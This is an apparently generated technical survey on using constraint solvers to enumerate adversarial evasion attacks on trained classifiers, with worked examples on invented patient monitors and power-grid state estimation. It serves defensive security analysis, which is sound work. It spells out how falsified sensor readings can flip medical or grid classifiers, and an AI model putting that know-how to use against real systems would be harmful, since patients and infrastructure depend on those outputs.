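# Enumerating Attacks on Trained Classifiers with Constraint Solvers

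## Listing every input change that defeats a trained classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns one of a few fixed labels to an input, which is a list of measured values called features. In a patient-monitoring system, the features might be heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen, and the labels "stable" and "needs treatment". A learning algorithm sets the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, from past examples. The parameters don't change after training, so the trained classifier is a mathematical function that always gives the same input the same label.

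An attacker can therefore cause a wrong label by changing the classifier's input, without altering the classifier. *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems* (Newaz, Haque and colleagues, 2020) calls this evasion, as opposed to poisoning, which corrupts the training data. The paper studies systems in which medical devices send readings wirelessly to a model whose output can trigger a new dose of medicine, so a false reading can lead to wrong treatment. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack).

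A trained classifier is a fixed function, so searching for evasion attacks is a mathematical problem with an exact answer. An analyst can write the function as logical and arithmetic constraints, add constraints for what the attacker may change and wants to achieve, and give them all to a constraint solver. The solver can find an attack or prove that none exists. With repeated queries, it can in principle list every attack.

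### The problem as a formula

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a notation that fits most of the literature. $\mathbb{F}$ is the set of all possible inputs, and the classifier $\kappa$ assigns input $x$ the label $\kappa(x)$. The attack starts from a true input $v$ with label $c = \kappa(v)$. The paper defines an adversarial example as any $x$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $v$ for which $\kappa(x) \neq c$. The distance can be the largest change to any one feature, the number of features changed, or several other measures. The definition can also include a condition $\xi(x)$ that holds only for inputs that obey the rules of the domain.

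Real attackers face limits that a single distance does not capture, such as a sensor they cannot reach. So let $B(v,x)$ stand for the attacker's whole budget: which features can change, how many at once, and by how much. The attacks on $v$ are then

$$A(v) = \{\, x \in \mathbb{F} : B(v,x) \,\wedge\, \xi(x) \,\wedge\, \kappa(x) \neq c \,\}.$$

For a targeted attack, the last condition becomes $\kappa(x) = t$, where $t$ is the label the attacker wants. If a second model screens inputs for abnormal data, $x$ must also pass that screen.

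Suppose, for example, that a monitor reads heart rate $h$, breathing rate $b$ and oxygen saturation $o$ in whole numbers. It outputs "needs treatment" if $h > 100$, or if both $b > 20$ and $o < 94$; otherwise it outputs "stable". The patient's true readings are 95, 18 and 96, so the correct output is "stable". The attacker can shift each reading by up to 20%, but oxygen saturation cannot exceed 100 because it is a percentage. So $h$ can be between 76 and 114, $b$ between 15 and 21, and $o$ between 77 and 100, which makes 6,552 possible inputs. The set $A(v)$ consists of the 2,777 inputs that the monitor labels "needs treatment".

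### Points, regions and sets

Each of those 2,777 inputs is an *attack point*, an altered input that stays within the budget and achieves the attacker's goal. Few defenders would want to read them one by one, and there would be infinitely many if the readings were real-valued.

An *attack region* is a set of inputs, usually a box of value ranges, in which every point is an attack point. Two boxes cover all the attack points in the example. In one, $h$ runs from 101 to 114 while $b$ and $o$ take any value the budget allows. In the other, $b$ is 21 and $o$ runs from 77 to 93, whatever $h$ is. These boxes overlap, and avoiding the overlap would require a different division, so the number of regions depends partly on how the analyst divides the space.

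An *attack set* is a set of features, without specific values, that can be changed within the budget to achieve the goal. Here, changing heart rate alone is enough, and so is changing breathing rate and oxygen together. Any larger set that contains one of these is also an attack set, which gives five in total. Only $\{h\}$ and $\{b,o\}$ are *minimal*, meaning that neither contains a smaller attack set.

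The counts for one monitor, one patient and one budget are thus 2,777, 2, 5 and 2. The counts can differ even more when the input is real-valued. Izza and Marques-Silva fit a linear classifier with a single feature, which outputs 1 when that feature is at least about 0.695. If the input is 0.7 and can change by up to 0.1, every number from 0.6 up to the threshold is an attack point, so there are infinitely many points, one region and one attack set.

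The defender's counterpart to an attack set is a *protection set*, a set of features that rules out every attack within the budget if they all keep their true values. In the example, the minimal protection sets are $\{h,b\}$ and $\{h,o\}$. Izza and Marques-Silva call a minimal attack set a "contrastive" explanation (what could change to alter the label) and a minimal protection set an "abductive" one (what suffices to keep it), each restricted to a given distance. The two families determine each other. The minimal protection sets are exactly the minimal sets of features that include at least one from every attack set.

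### Finding one attack, proving there is none, listing them all

One member of $A(v)$ is enough to show that a classifier is vulnerable at $v$. Many fast methods search for one guided by the classifier's behaviour, but they can miss attacks, so a failed search does not show that none exists. Haque, Rahman and Uluagac (2024) describe SHChecker, their tool for analysing patient-monitoring systems, in the journal paper *Formal Threat Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Control Systems*. They note that heuristic attack methods run much faster than formal ones but cannot guarantee to find an attack that exists.

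Proving that $A(v)$ is empty requires a *complete* method, which, given enough time, either finds an attack on the encoded model or proves that none exists. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) presents an early method of this kind for image classifiers. An image region contains too many points to try, possibly infinitely many, so the method divides the possible changes into small discrete steps and searches those exhaustively. The guarantee applies to a stated region and family of image changes, and it holds only if the steps are small enough that the search misses no label change within a step.

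*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) points out that a solver's "yes" establishes that at least one violating input exists, but not how many others there are. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) describes three versions of the problem for neural networks: deciding whether a violation exists, counting the inputs that satisfy a property, and returning the safe or unsafe regions themselves. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can return these regions exactly.

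Listing every attack lets a defender plan which inputs to secure. Suppose a solver is asked for one attack on the invented monitor and returns a heart rate of 101. The hospital secures the heart-rate sensor, and the attacker switches to breathing and oxygen. If the solver instead lists both minimal attack sets, the hospital can see that securing the heart-rate sensor and either of the other two blocks both attacks, and it can choose the cheaper of those two to secure.

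Rahman, Datta and Al-Shaer (2019), in *Security Design against Stealthy Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, carried out this plan on a power grid rather than a classifier. They used a standard test grid with 14 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet) and assumed that an attacker could falsify at most 10 meter readings at once. Their solver listed 85 attacks. A second solver model found eight readings that, if secured together, block all 85 attacks, and showed that no set of six or fewer is enough.

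A partial list of attacks could have been enough to show that securing six readings is too few, because if no six readings block every attack on part of the list, no six can block the whole list. Showing that the chosen eight suffice requires either all 85 attacks or a separate proof that no attack remains once those eight are secure. Without such a proof, a defence built on an incomplete list may only redirect the attacker to attacks the list omits. The full list can also grow quickly with the attacker's budget. On the same grid, Rahman and colleagues counted 1,217 attacks at a limit of 14 altered readings and 41,802 at a limit of 20.

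### What the solvers take in and return

A SAT solver takes a formula over variables that can only be true or false. It returns values that make the formula true ("satisfiable"), or it reports that no such values exist ("unsatisfiable"). An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain numbers and comparisons between them. For the invented monitor it would receive

$$76 \le h \le 114 \;\wedge\; 15 \le b \le 21 \;\wedge\; 77 \le o \le 100 \;\wedge\; \bigl(h > 100 \,\vee\, (b > 20 \wedge o < 94)\bigr)$$

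and might return $h = 101$, $b = 18$, $o = 96$. This is an attack point, and anyone can check it by feeding it to the monitor. If the budget shrinks from 20% to 5%, heart rate can reach at most 99 and breathing rate 18. Neither route to the wrong label is open any more, and the solver reports "unsatisfiable". Here that report is a proof that no attack exists within the budget.

Such solvers search more efficiently than by trying every combination. In the classic procedure, which Haque and colleagues summarise, the solver picks a true/false variable, assumes a value for it, simplifies the formula and continues. When it reaches a contradiction, it backs up and tries the other value. Each contradiction also lets it skip other combinations that would fail for the same reason. In the worst case the work still doubles with every added variable, though in practice it is often far less.

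Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) treats the search for attacks as an optimisation problem. The solver takes linear equations and inequalities, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a linear quantity to maximise or minimise. It returns the best achievable value and the variables that produce it, or reports that the constraints contradict each other. Most classifiers compute a score for each label and output the label with the highest score. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that attacks can be found by maximising the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one, over all wrong labels and all permitted changes. If the maximum is positive, the change that produces it causes misclassification. If the maximum is zero or less, no adversarial example exists. Ruling out adversarial examples this way requires the global maximum, so a method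 that stops at a local maximum is not enough.

After the solver finds a solution, the analyst adds a *blocking clause*, a constraint that excludes that solution, and runs the solver again. The analyst repeats this until the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means the list is complete.

### From power grids to learned models

This way of studying attacks comes from research on electricity grids. A control centre cannot observe a grid's state directly, so it estimates the state from meter readings. In the simplified linear model, the readings $z$ and the state $x$ satisfy $z = Hx + e$, where the matrix $H$ describes the grid and $e$ is measurement error. The centre then compares the actual readings with those its estimate predicts, and raises an alarm if the gap is too large. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011; first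 published in 2009) showed that an attacker can evade this check by adding false data of the form $a = Hc$, which shifts the estimated state by $c$ and leaves the gap unchanged. In simulations of a grid with 1,122 meters, tampering with 10 of them was usually enough to introduce a chosen error into one state variable.

Liu and colleagues used the term attack vector for $a$, the list of numbers to add to the readings. Their fast method for building one from only a few meters could miss an attack that existed. Rahman, Al-Shaer and Rahman (2013), in *A formal model for verifying stealthy attacks on state estimation*, instead wrote the grid and the attacker's limits as constraints, whose solution is an attack vector whenever one exists. In the 2019 paper, an attack vector is instead a combination of readings to falsify and state variables that come out wrong, without the amounts. This change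 made complete lists possible, because there are only finitely many such combinations. *IoTSAT* (2017), by Mohsin, Anwar and colleagues, applied SMT analysis to networks of connected devices. It models the devices' configurations, the network and the users' policies, and identifies the threats they allow.

The constraints for a grid come from physics, and those for a rule-based device come from its written rules. A learned model has neither, so the analyst has to extract constraints from the model itself. *A Novel Framework for Threat Analysis of Machine Learning-based Smart Healthcare Systems* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) does this with the first version of SHChecker. SHChecker encodes two trained models, a classifier that labels the patient's condition and an anomaly detector that checks whether the readings look normal for that label. If the solver finds no attack, SHChecker gives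 the attacker access to more resources and tries again until it finds one or has no more resources to add. The anomaly detector matters because simpler checks let through attacks that would fail in practice. *MISGUIDE* (Haque, Mali and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on grids, criticises existing analyses for assuming a rule-based detector, since some of the attacks they produce are crude enough for a learned detector to catch.

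Both meanings of "attack vector" carried over into the SHChecker papers. In the 2024 paper's abstract, an attack vector is a set of sensor measurements to alter, while in its formal model, it is the injected values. The paper counts attack vectors but gives no rule for when two of them are the same, so two different false heart rates might count once or twice. This ambiguity is common in this literature, so a published count may refer to attack sets, attack points, or the outputs a particular program printed before it stopped.

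The main assumption is that the analyst has the trained model's parameters. SHChecker takes them as input, and Huang and colleagues work from a network's code and trained weights. Haque and colleagues build their constraints from the thresholds in the decision tree and the weights in the other classifiers, so their analysis is white-box in the usual sense, although the 2021 preprint calls it "black-box", a term that usually means working without access to the model's internals. An organisation that trained its own model can easily meet this assumption, but a hospital that bought a sealed product may have no way to get the parameters.

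A listed attack can work even if the attacker doesn't know the parameters, though it may be hard to find without them. The list contains every attack possible within the budget, which can be more than a particular attacker would discover. An analyst can account for an attacker's limited knowledge by adding a constraint. Rahman and colleagues did this for the power grid by requiring the attacker to know a line's electrical properties in order to falsify its flow readings.

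## Decision trees and tree ensembles as constraints

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests. Each test compares one feature with a fixed number, called a threshold, and the result decides which test comes next. The series ends at a leaf, which holds the label the tree assigns. Because every test is an inequality, a tree is the easiest kind of trained model to turn into constraints.

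For example, a hypothetical monitor reads heart rate $H$, systolic blood pressure $P$ and oxygen saturation $O$. Its decision tree outputs "alarm" if $H$ is above 95. Otherwise, it tests $P$ and outputs "stable" if $P$ is at most 140. If $P$ is above 140, it tests $O$ and outputs "alarm" if $O$ is at most 92 and "stable" otherwise.

### From paths to formulas

Haque and colleagues build the constraints in three steps. A test with threshold $T$ becomes "at most $T$" on its left branch and "greater than $T$" on its right branch. A path from the first test (the root) to a leaf becomes the conjunction of the conditions along it, so all of them must hold. A label becomes the disjunction of the paths that end in it, so one of them must hold. For the monitor this gives

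$$\text{alarm} \iff (H>95)\;\vee\;(H\le 95 \wedge P>140 \wedge O\le 92)$$

$$\text{stable} \iff (H\le 95 \wedge P\le 140)\;\vee\;(H\le 95 \wedge P>140 \wedge O>92)$$

Every input satisfies exactly one of these four conjunctions, because each test sends it only one way. If a path tests the same feature several times, only the tightest limits matter, so each path reduces to one interval per feature, and these intervals define a box. The leaves' boxes fill the input space without overlapping, so an analyst can count attack points by adding the counts for each leaf.

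The encoder has to follow the software's rule for inputs whose feature value equals a split's threshold. Trees in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, send these inputs left, while trees in XGBoost, a program for training tree ensembles, send them right. If the encoder uses the wrong rule, the formula can give these inputs the wrong label.

### A single tree needs no search

If the budget sets a separate range for each feature, it is a box too. An attacker can reach a leaf exactly when the leaf's interval overlaps the budget's interval for every feature. Checking all the leaves takes about one interval comparison per feature for each leaf. For a tree with 1,000 leaves and 20 features, that is about 20,000 comparisons, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

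The same pass yields the attack sets. For each reachable leaf with a wrong label, the attacker must change exactly the features whose true values lie outside the leaf's intervals. The analyst then discards any set that contains another, which leaves all the minimal attack sets. A limit on how many features can change at once only removes the sets that are too large.

Suppose the patient's true readings are $H=90$, $P=130$ and $O=96$, so the correct output is "stable". The attacker can change each reading by a fixed percentage, and oxygen cannot exceed 100.

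| Change allowed | Range of $H$ | Range of $P$ | Range of $O$ | Minimal attack sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81–99 | 117–143 | 86.4–100 | $\{H\}$ and $\{P,O\}$ |
| 7% | 83.7–96.3 | 120.9–139.1 | 89.3–100 | $\{H\}$ |
| 5% | 85.5–94.5 | 123.5–136.5 | 91.2–100 | none |

At 10%, the attacker can reach both alarm leaves. At 7%, the attacker can still push oxygen below 92 but cannot raise blood pressure past 140, so only the heart-rate attack remains. At 5%, heart rate can reach only 94.5, and no attack exists. The heart-rate attack becomes possible just above 5/90, or about 5.6%, when heart rate can pass 95. The other attack becomes possible just above 10/130, or about 7.7%, when blood pressure can pass 140. Oxygen has to fall by only 4.2%.

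This shortcut works only if the budget treats each feature separately. SHChecker's anomaly detector adds constraints that link pairs of readings. Comparing intervals one feature at a time cannot determine whether those constraints can be satisfied, so a solver is still useful even when the classifier is a single tree.

### Ensembles combine one leaf from every tree

A single tree tends to fit its training data too closely, so practitioners often combine many trees into an ensemble. A random forest combines trees that are each trained on a random part of the data, either by majority vote or by averaging their scores. A boosted ensemble adds up the scores of trees trained one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it.

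*Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) uses one definition for both majority-vote and boosted ensembles. Each leaf carries a label and a weight. An input reaches one leaf in every tree, and the ensemble adds up the weights of those leaves separately for each label and predicts the label with the largest total. In a majority vote, every leaf has the same weight. In a boosted ensemble, all the leaves of one tree have the same label, and their weights can be negative. With only two labels, it is enough to compare a single sum with a threshold.

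Suppose we call the monitor's tree A and add a tree B that outputs "alarm" only if $H$ is at most 92 and $O$ is at most 90. In both trees an alarm leaf scores 1 and a stable leaf scores −2, and the ensemble outputs "alarm" if the two scores sum to more than 0. The sum can only be 2, −1 or −4, so the ensemble outputs "alarm" only if both trees reach an alarm leaf.

With 10% changes, an attacker can reach an alarm leaf in either tree alone. But raising $H$ above 95, which is enough for tree A, rules out tree B's alarm leaf, which requires $H \le 92$. The only compatible pair of alarm leaves requires $H \le 92$, $P > 140$ and $O \le 90$. Heart rate alone is therefore no longer an attack set, and $\{P,O\}$ is the only minimal one. With 7% changes, a false heart rate was enough to defeat tree A, but the ensemble has no attack.

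An analyst therefore has to check whole combinations of leaves. If each of $B$ trees has depth $d$, meaning at most $d$ tests on a path, there are up to $2^{d \cdot B}$ combinations (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019, *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*). For 25 trees of depth 10, that is $2^{250}$, or about $10^{75}$. Many combinations are impossible because their leaves contradict each other, as when one requires $H > 95$ and another $H \le 92$, but finding the consistent ones also takes work.

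Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that deciding whether any input makes a tree ensemble output a positive score is NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof uses a reduction from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three true/false conditions to hold, and the problem is to decide whether all the clauses can hold at once.

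Kantchelian and colleagues turn each clause of the formula into a tree that tests the clause's three variables in turn. Exactly one leaf of each tree corresponds to the clause being false. That leaf scores $-m$, where $m$ is the number of clauses, and every other leaf scores 1. An input that satisfies all the clauses scores $m$, while an input that fails any clause scores at most $-m + (m-1) = -1$. So a positive score is possible exactly when the formula can be satisfied. The trees are only three tests deep and the attacker has no budget limit, so the difficulty comes entirely from combining many trees. The result concerns the worst case, and they point out that the ensembles people actually train may be easier.

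### Encoding an ensemble for a MILP solver

Thresholds divide each feature's range into intervals, and all values in an interval follow the same branches. In the two-tree monitor, $H$ has three intervals, $P$ has two and $O$ has three, which gives 18 cells, each with a constant output. A solver can work with these cells instead of real numbers without losing accuracy.

Kantchelian and colleagues do this with two groups of variables. A threshold variable is 1 if a feature is at or below a given threshold and 0 otherwise. The monitor's threshold variables are $h_{92}$ and $h_{95}$ for heart rate, $p_{140}$ for blood pressure, and $o_{90}$ and $o_{92}$ for oxygen. A leaf variable is 1 if the input reaches that leaf. Tree A's leaves are $a_1$ if $H>95$ and, if $H\le95$, $a_2$ ($P\le140$), $a_3$ ($P>140$ and $O\le92$) and $a_4$ ($P>140$ and $O>92$). Tree B's leaves are $b_1$ if $H>92$ and, if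 $H\le92$, $b_2$ ($O\le90$) and $b_3$ ($O>90$).

A reading at or below 92 is also at or below 95, and a similar rule holds for oxygen:

$$h_{92}\le h_{95}, \qquad o_{90}\le o_{92}.$$

Each tree has exactly one active leaf, and that leaf must agree with the tests on its path:

$$a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4=1,\quad a_2+a_3+a_4=h_{95},\quad a_2\le p_{140}\le 1-(a_3+a_4),\quad a_3\le o_{92}\le 1-a_4,$$

$$b_1+b_2+b_3=1,\quad b_2+b_3=h_{92},\quad b_2\le o_{90}\le 1-b_3.$$

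The constraint for the wrong label adds up the scores of the active leaves:

$$a_1-2a_2+a_3-2a_4-2b_1+b_2-2b_3\ge 1.$$

The sum reaches 1 only if tree B's alarm leaf is active, so the solver sets $b_2=1$. That forces $h_{92}=1$ and $o_{90}=1$, which in turn force $h_{95}=1$ and $o_{92}=1$ and rule out $a_1$ and $a_4$. Of the two leaves left in tree A, only $a_3$ gives an alarm, and it requires $p_{140}=0$, meaning a blood pressure above 140. A 10% budget allows this, so the solver finds an attack. With a 7% budget, blood pressure stays below 140, so $p_{140}=1$ and the constraints contradict each other, which proves that no attack exists.

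The threshold variables also measure the size of an attack. For this patient, the number of readings that must change is

$$(1-h_{92})+(1-p_{140})+o_{92},$$

because the true readings satisfy $H\le92$, $P\le140$ and $O>92$. Minimising this quantity gives 2. Requiring it to be at most 1 makes the constraints unsatisfiable, which proves that no single false reading is enough. With other coefficients the same variables measure the total change or the sum of squared changes, and one extra variable handles the largest single change. Rules of the domain fit in too. If a category is stored as several yes/no features, for example, one more equation makes sure that exactly one of them is "yes".

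Only the threshold variables have to be declared as integers. The leaf variables can be declared as continuous between 0 and 1, because the other constraints force them to 0 or 1. This leaves the solver fewer variables to branch on.

Ties between labels also need care. Kantchelian and colleagues assign the positive label only to scores above zero, but their constraint for attacking a negative input also accepts a score of exactly zero, so it can admit an input whose label has not changed. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the wanted label to lead by a small fixed margin. This excludes ties but would also miss a real attack whose lead is smaller than the margin.

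### Encoding an ensemble for SMT and MaxSAT solvers

An SMT solver accepts numbers and comparisons directly, so the formula can stay close to the trees. Sato, Kuruma and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges*, write each path as an implication from its tests to the score of its leaf. For tree A, with score $y_A$, this gives

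$$(H>95 \rightarrow y_A=1)\;\wedge\;(H\le95\wedge P\le140 \rightarrow y_A=-2)\;\wedge\;\cdots$$

Another constraint sets the ensemble's output to the sum or average of the trees' scores. Sato and colleagues then add limits on the input and the negation of the property they want to prove, so any solution is an input that violates the property. The formula's length grows only linearly with the number of paths, but the solver still has to find a consistent combination of them.

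A SAT solver works only with true/false variables, so comparing total scores means translating long weighted sums into logic, which can take a very large formula. *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) avoids this translation by using MaxSAT, an extension of SAT. A MaxSAT solver must satisfy every hard clause, and it maximizes the total weight of the soft clauses it satisfies.

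The hard clauses in their encoding describe the order of the thresholds, the conditions on each path and the rule that each tree has one active leaf. The leaf scores become the weights of the soft clauses. To test whether label $j$ can replace the current label $i$, the solver maximises the score of $j$ minus the score of $i$. If the maximum is negative, no permitted input gets label $j$ instead of $i$. If it is zero or more, the solver returns an input on which $j$ at least ties with $i$. A classifier with $K$ labels needs up to $K-1$ queries, one for each label other than $i$.

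Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate this with six small boosted trees that sort iris flowers into three species. One flower, with a petal length of 1.4, scores 0.723 for the species setosa, −0.404 for versicolor and −0.416 for virginica. If an attacker can change every measurement except petal length, setosa keeps its 0.723 because its two trees test only petal length. Versicolor can reach at most 0.641, and virginica stays at −0.416. Their largest possible margins over setosa are therefore negative, at about −0.08 and −1.14, so petal length alone is a protection set even against unlimited changes to the other three measurements. Petal length alone is also an attack set, because raising it to 2.45 and changing nothing else lowers setosa's score to −0.415, just below versicolor's.

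This encoding is still in use. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) applied it to boosted ensembles with 50 trees per label, each at most three or four tests deep. The largest formula had 102,611 clauses.

The best encoding depends on how the trees' outputs are combined. Khouna and colleagues compared MILP, SMT and MaxSAT with constraint programming, in which each numerical feature becomes an integer identifying the interval it falls in. Unlike the version by Ignatiev and colleagues, their MaxSAT encoding uses soft clauses to measure the distance from the true input and hard clauses to enforce the label. On random forests that take a majority vote, MaxSAT was generally fastest, since counting votes is close to pure logic. On ensembles that add up numerical scores, constraint programming was fastest, and MILP was close when model-building time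 was excluded. The SMT method came first in only one of 3,380 comparisons. In these tests each solver had to find the nearest input with a chosen label, so the ranking may not hold for listing every attack.

### Splitting the input space into regions

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's tool, VoTE, goes through the trees one at a time without a general-purpose solver, keeping track of a box of inputs and a running score. At each test, it splits the box in two and explores both halves. When it reaches a leaf, it adds the leaf's score and takes the box to the next tree. If a half is empty, no input can follow that path, so VoTE drops it and every combination that would have started from it. It explores the half with fewer points first to find empty boxes early.

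For the two-tree monitor and a 10% budget, there are 4 × 3 = 12 combinations of leaves. Three are empty because tree A's leaf for $H>95$ is incompatible with both of tree B's leaves for $H\le92$, and tree A's leaf for $O>92$ is incompatible with tree B's leaf for $O\le90$. The other nine are boxes in which the score is constant, and the only box with a positive score is an attack region. VoTE's standard checker stops at the first box that violates the property. A checker that recorded each such box and continued would list every attack region.

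VoTE can sometimes avoid enumeration. Adding up the lowest leaf score in every tree gives a lower limit on the ensemble's output, and adding up the highest gives an upper limit. This requires checking each leaf only once. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani prove that these limits are always valid, but they can be too loose to settle the question. With a 7% budget, each of the monitor's trees can reach an alarm leaf on its own, so the upper limit is 2 even if the analyst leaves out unreachable leaves. The true maximum is −1 because no single input reaches both alarm leaves. With a 5% budget, neither tree can reach an alarm leaf, and the upper limit alone proves that there is no attack.

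Sato and colleagues were designing a filter to catch dangerous inputs before they reached the model. Listing such inputs one by one would have taken far too long, so their method starts from a violating input found by the SMT solver and grows a box around it. The method extends the box by a small step along one feature and uses the solver to check whether the added slice contains another violation. If it does, the slice joins the box. If not, the method records the slice as safe and tries other directions, and it may return to that side after the box has grown elsewhere. When the box can grow no further, the method excludes it and searches the remaining space, stopping once the solver finds no violation outside the boxes.

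The boxes cover every violation, but they can also contain many harmless inputs, because the method adds a whole slice if it contains even one violation. For Tree A, suppose the budget is 10% and the solver first returns a heart rate of 97 with the other readings unchanged. The box grows until it covers all permitted values of $P$ and $O$. Every slice with $H$ at or below 95 then contains violations in the corner where $P>140$ and $O\le92$, so the method adds those slices too. The final box covers the entire budget, although attack points make up only about 26% of its volume.

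To reduce this waste, Sato and colleagues split large boxes along the edges of the safe slices they have recorded and discard any piece in which the solver finds no violation. They tested the method on 100 boosted trees that predict house prices from seven features. One property required the predicted price to be at least 500,000 for any house with a living area of at least 7,000. The method found a box containing violations and, after 822 calls to the solver, reduced it to five pieces that together had 74% of the original volume. Another property required every predicted price to be below 10 million, and a single call proved that there were no violations.

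VoTE gives a defender exact regions, but there can be very many of them. Sato and colleagues' method produces fewer boxes, though they are only approximate. A filter built from these boxes stops every violation but also rejects some legitimate inputs, which in a patient monitor could mean missing a real emergency.

### Training ensembles that are easy to check

The hardness result applies to ensembles in general, so a developer can try to train one that avoids the hard cases. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) names this approach verifiable learning and identifies a class of "large-spread" ensembles whose robustness a program can check in polynomial time. The training method prunes an ordinary ensemble until it belongs to this class. In experiments on public datasets, the pruned ensembles lost limited accuracy but were usually more robust than ordinary ones and much faster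 to check.

One helpful restriction of this kind is to space out the thresholds. Suppose an attacker can move a reading by at most $\delta$ in either direction, and the thresholds that different trees apply to that reading are more than $2\delta$ apart. The attacker's range then contains thresholds from at most one tree. If this holds for every reading, the choice of leaf in one tree never limits the choice in another. The analyst can then pick the worst reachable leaf in each tree separately and add up the scores, so the quick upper limit becomes exact. The two-tree monitor lacks this property because its heart-rate thresholds of 92 and 95 are both within reach of a 10% change.

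The 2023 method covered only ensembles that take a majority vote. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends it to boosted ensembles. The check becomes an optimisation problem, which the paper solves efficiently in practical cases. The resulting models matched state-of-the-art accuracy, while checks of conventional ensembles again failed to scale to larger models.

Training an ensemble for robustness alone can make it harder to check. Kantchelian and colleagues added attack points to the training data of a boosted ensemble, which made it much harder to defeat by changing a few features, but their MILP solver was still searching for an optimal attack after a day. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added random noise to their training data. The new ensembles were more robust in most cases but slower to check, by a factor of up to 21, because their trees had fewer short branches and therefore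 more combinations of paths.

Another option is to replace the trees with ensembles of rules, which have a simpler structure. Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva do this in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, and report that SAT and MaxSAT methods for explaining tree ensembles often fail to scale as the trees become deeper and more numerous. Adding the attacker's budget as a constraint turns the explanations they look for into minimal protection sets, so a model that is easier to explain in this sense may also be easier to check for attacks.

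## Logistic regression and neural networks as constraints

A tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold. Logistic regression and neural networks multiply the features by fixed numbers, called weights, and add up the results, so a change in one feature can offset a change in another. The attacker's possible changes therefore have to be considered together, even when the budget limits each feature separately.

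### The label depends only on the linear scores

Logistic regression computes a score for each label $g$, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant called the bias: $s_g = w_{g1}x_1 + \dots + w_{gn}x_n + b_g$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities,

$$p_g = \frac{e^{s_g}}{\sum_h e^{s_h}},$$

and the classifier outputs the label with the highest probability. MILP solvers and SMT solvers for linear arithmetic do not accept exponentials, so they cannot take this formula as it stands.

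They don't need it. All the probabilities have the same denominator, and $e^s$ always rises with $s$, so the label with the highest probability is also the label with the highest score. Apart from ties, the classifier outputs label $c$ exactly when

$$\bigwedge_{j \neq c} \; s_c > s_j .$$

*Incorrect by Construction* (Papusha, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses this form for a handwritten-digit classifier, where "the label is 7" becomes nine linear inequalities. A targeted attack has to satisfy all nine inequalities for the wanted label, while an untargeted attack only needs one other label to score higher than the true one.

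With two labels, only the difference $z$ between the scores matters, and the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which exceeds one half exactly when $z > 0$. A hospital that wants an alarm whenever the probability exceeds 0.2 can use $z > \ln(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.39$, which is still linear. Replacing the probabilities with linear constraints on the scores fails only if there are three or more labels and the rule refers to the probability itself, such as "act only if the top label has a probability above 0.9".

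Haque and colleagues write the softmax into SHChecker's constraints and then replace it with a Taylor series, a polynomial that approximates a function near one point. They acknowledge that this loses some information. It can also put the labels in the wrong order. For example, $e^s$ is approximately $1 + s + s^2/2$ near zero, but this polynomial equals 2.5 at $s=-3$ and 0.5 at $s=-1$, so it ranks the lower score first. The shorter polynomial $1+s$ keeps the order, but only because it adds 1 to each score. For logistic regression, comparing the scores directly is simpler and exact.

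### Attack sets from a list of gains

Suppose a hospital replaces the tree in its monitor with logistic regression. The monitor computes

$$z = 0.08H + 0.05P - 0.2O + 4$$

and outputs "alarm" if $z$ is above 0. For the patient with $H=90$, $P=130$ and $O=96$, the score is $7.2 + 6.5 - 19.2 + 4 = -1.5$, so the output is "stable". An attacker who wants a false alarm has to raise the score by more than 1.5.

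Each feature has a fixed maximum gain, which is its weight multiplied by the largest permitted change in the direction that raises the score. The attacker raises heart rate and blood pressure, which have positive weights, and lowers oxygen, which has a negative weight. A set of features is an attack set exactly when its maximum gains add up to more than 1.5.

| Change allowed | Gain from $H$ | Gain from $P$ | Gain from $O$ | Minimal attack sets |
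|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 1.92 | $\{O\}$ |
| 7% | 0.504 | 0.455 | 1.344 | $\{H,O\}$ and $\{P,O\}$ |
| 5% | 0.36 | 0.325 | 0.96 | $\{H,P,O\}$ |
| 4% | 0.288 | 0.26 | 0.768 | none |

With 10% changes, a false oxygen reading is enough by itself, while false heart rate and blood pressure readings together gain only 1.37. With the tree, a false heart rate was enough for the same patient and budget, but a false oxygen reading was not. The sensor that most needs securing can therefore depend on the model as much as on the patient.

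The analyst finds a smallest attack set by adding the gains from largest to smallest until the total passes 1.5. With 7% changes, oxygen gives 1.344 and heart rate brings the total to 1.848, so the smallest attack needs two features. No smaller set works, because the $k$ largest gains add up to at least as much as any other $k$ gains.

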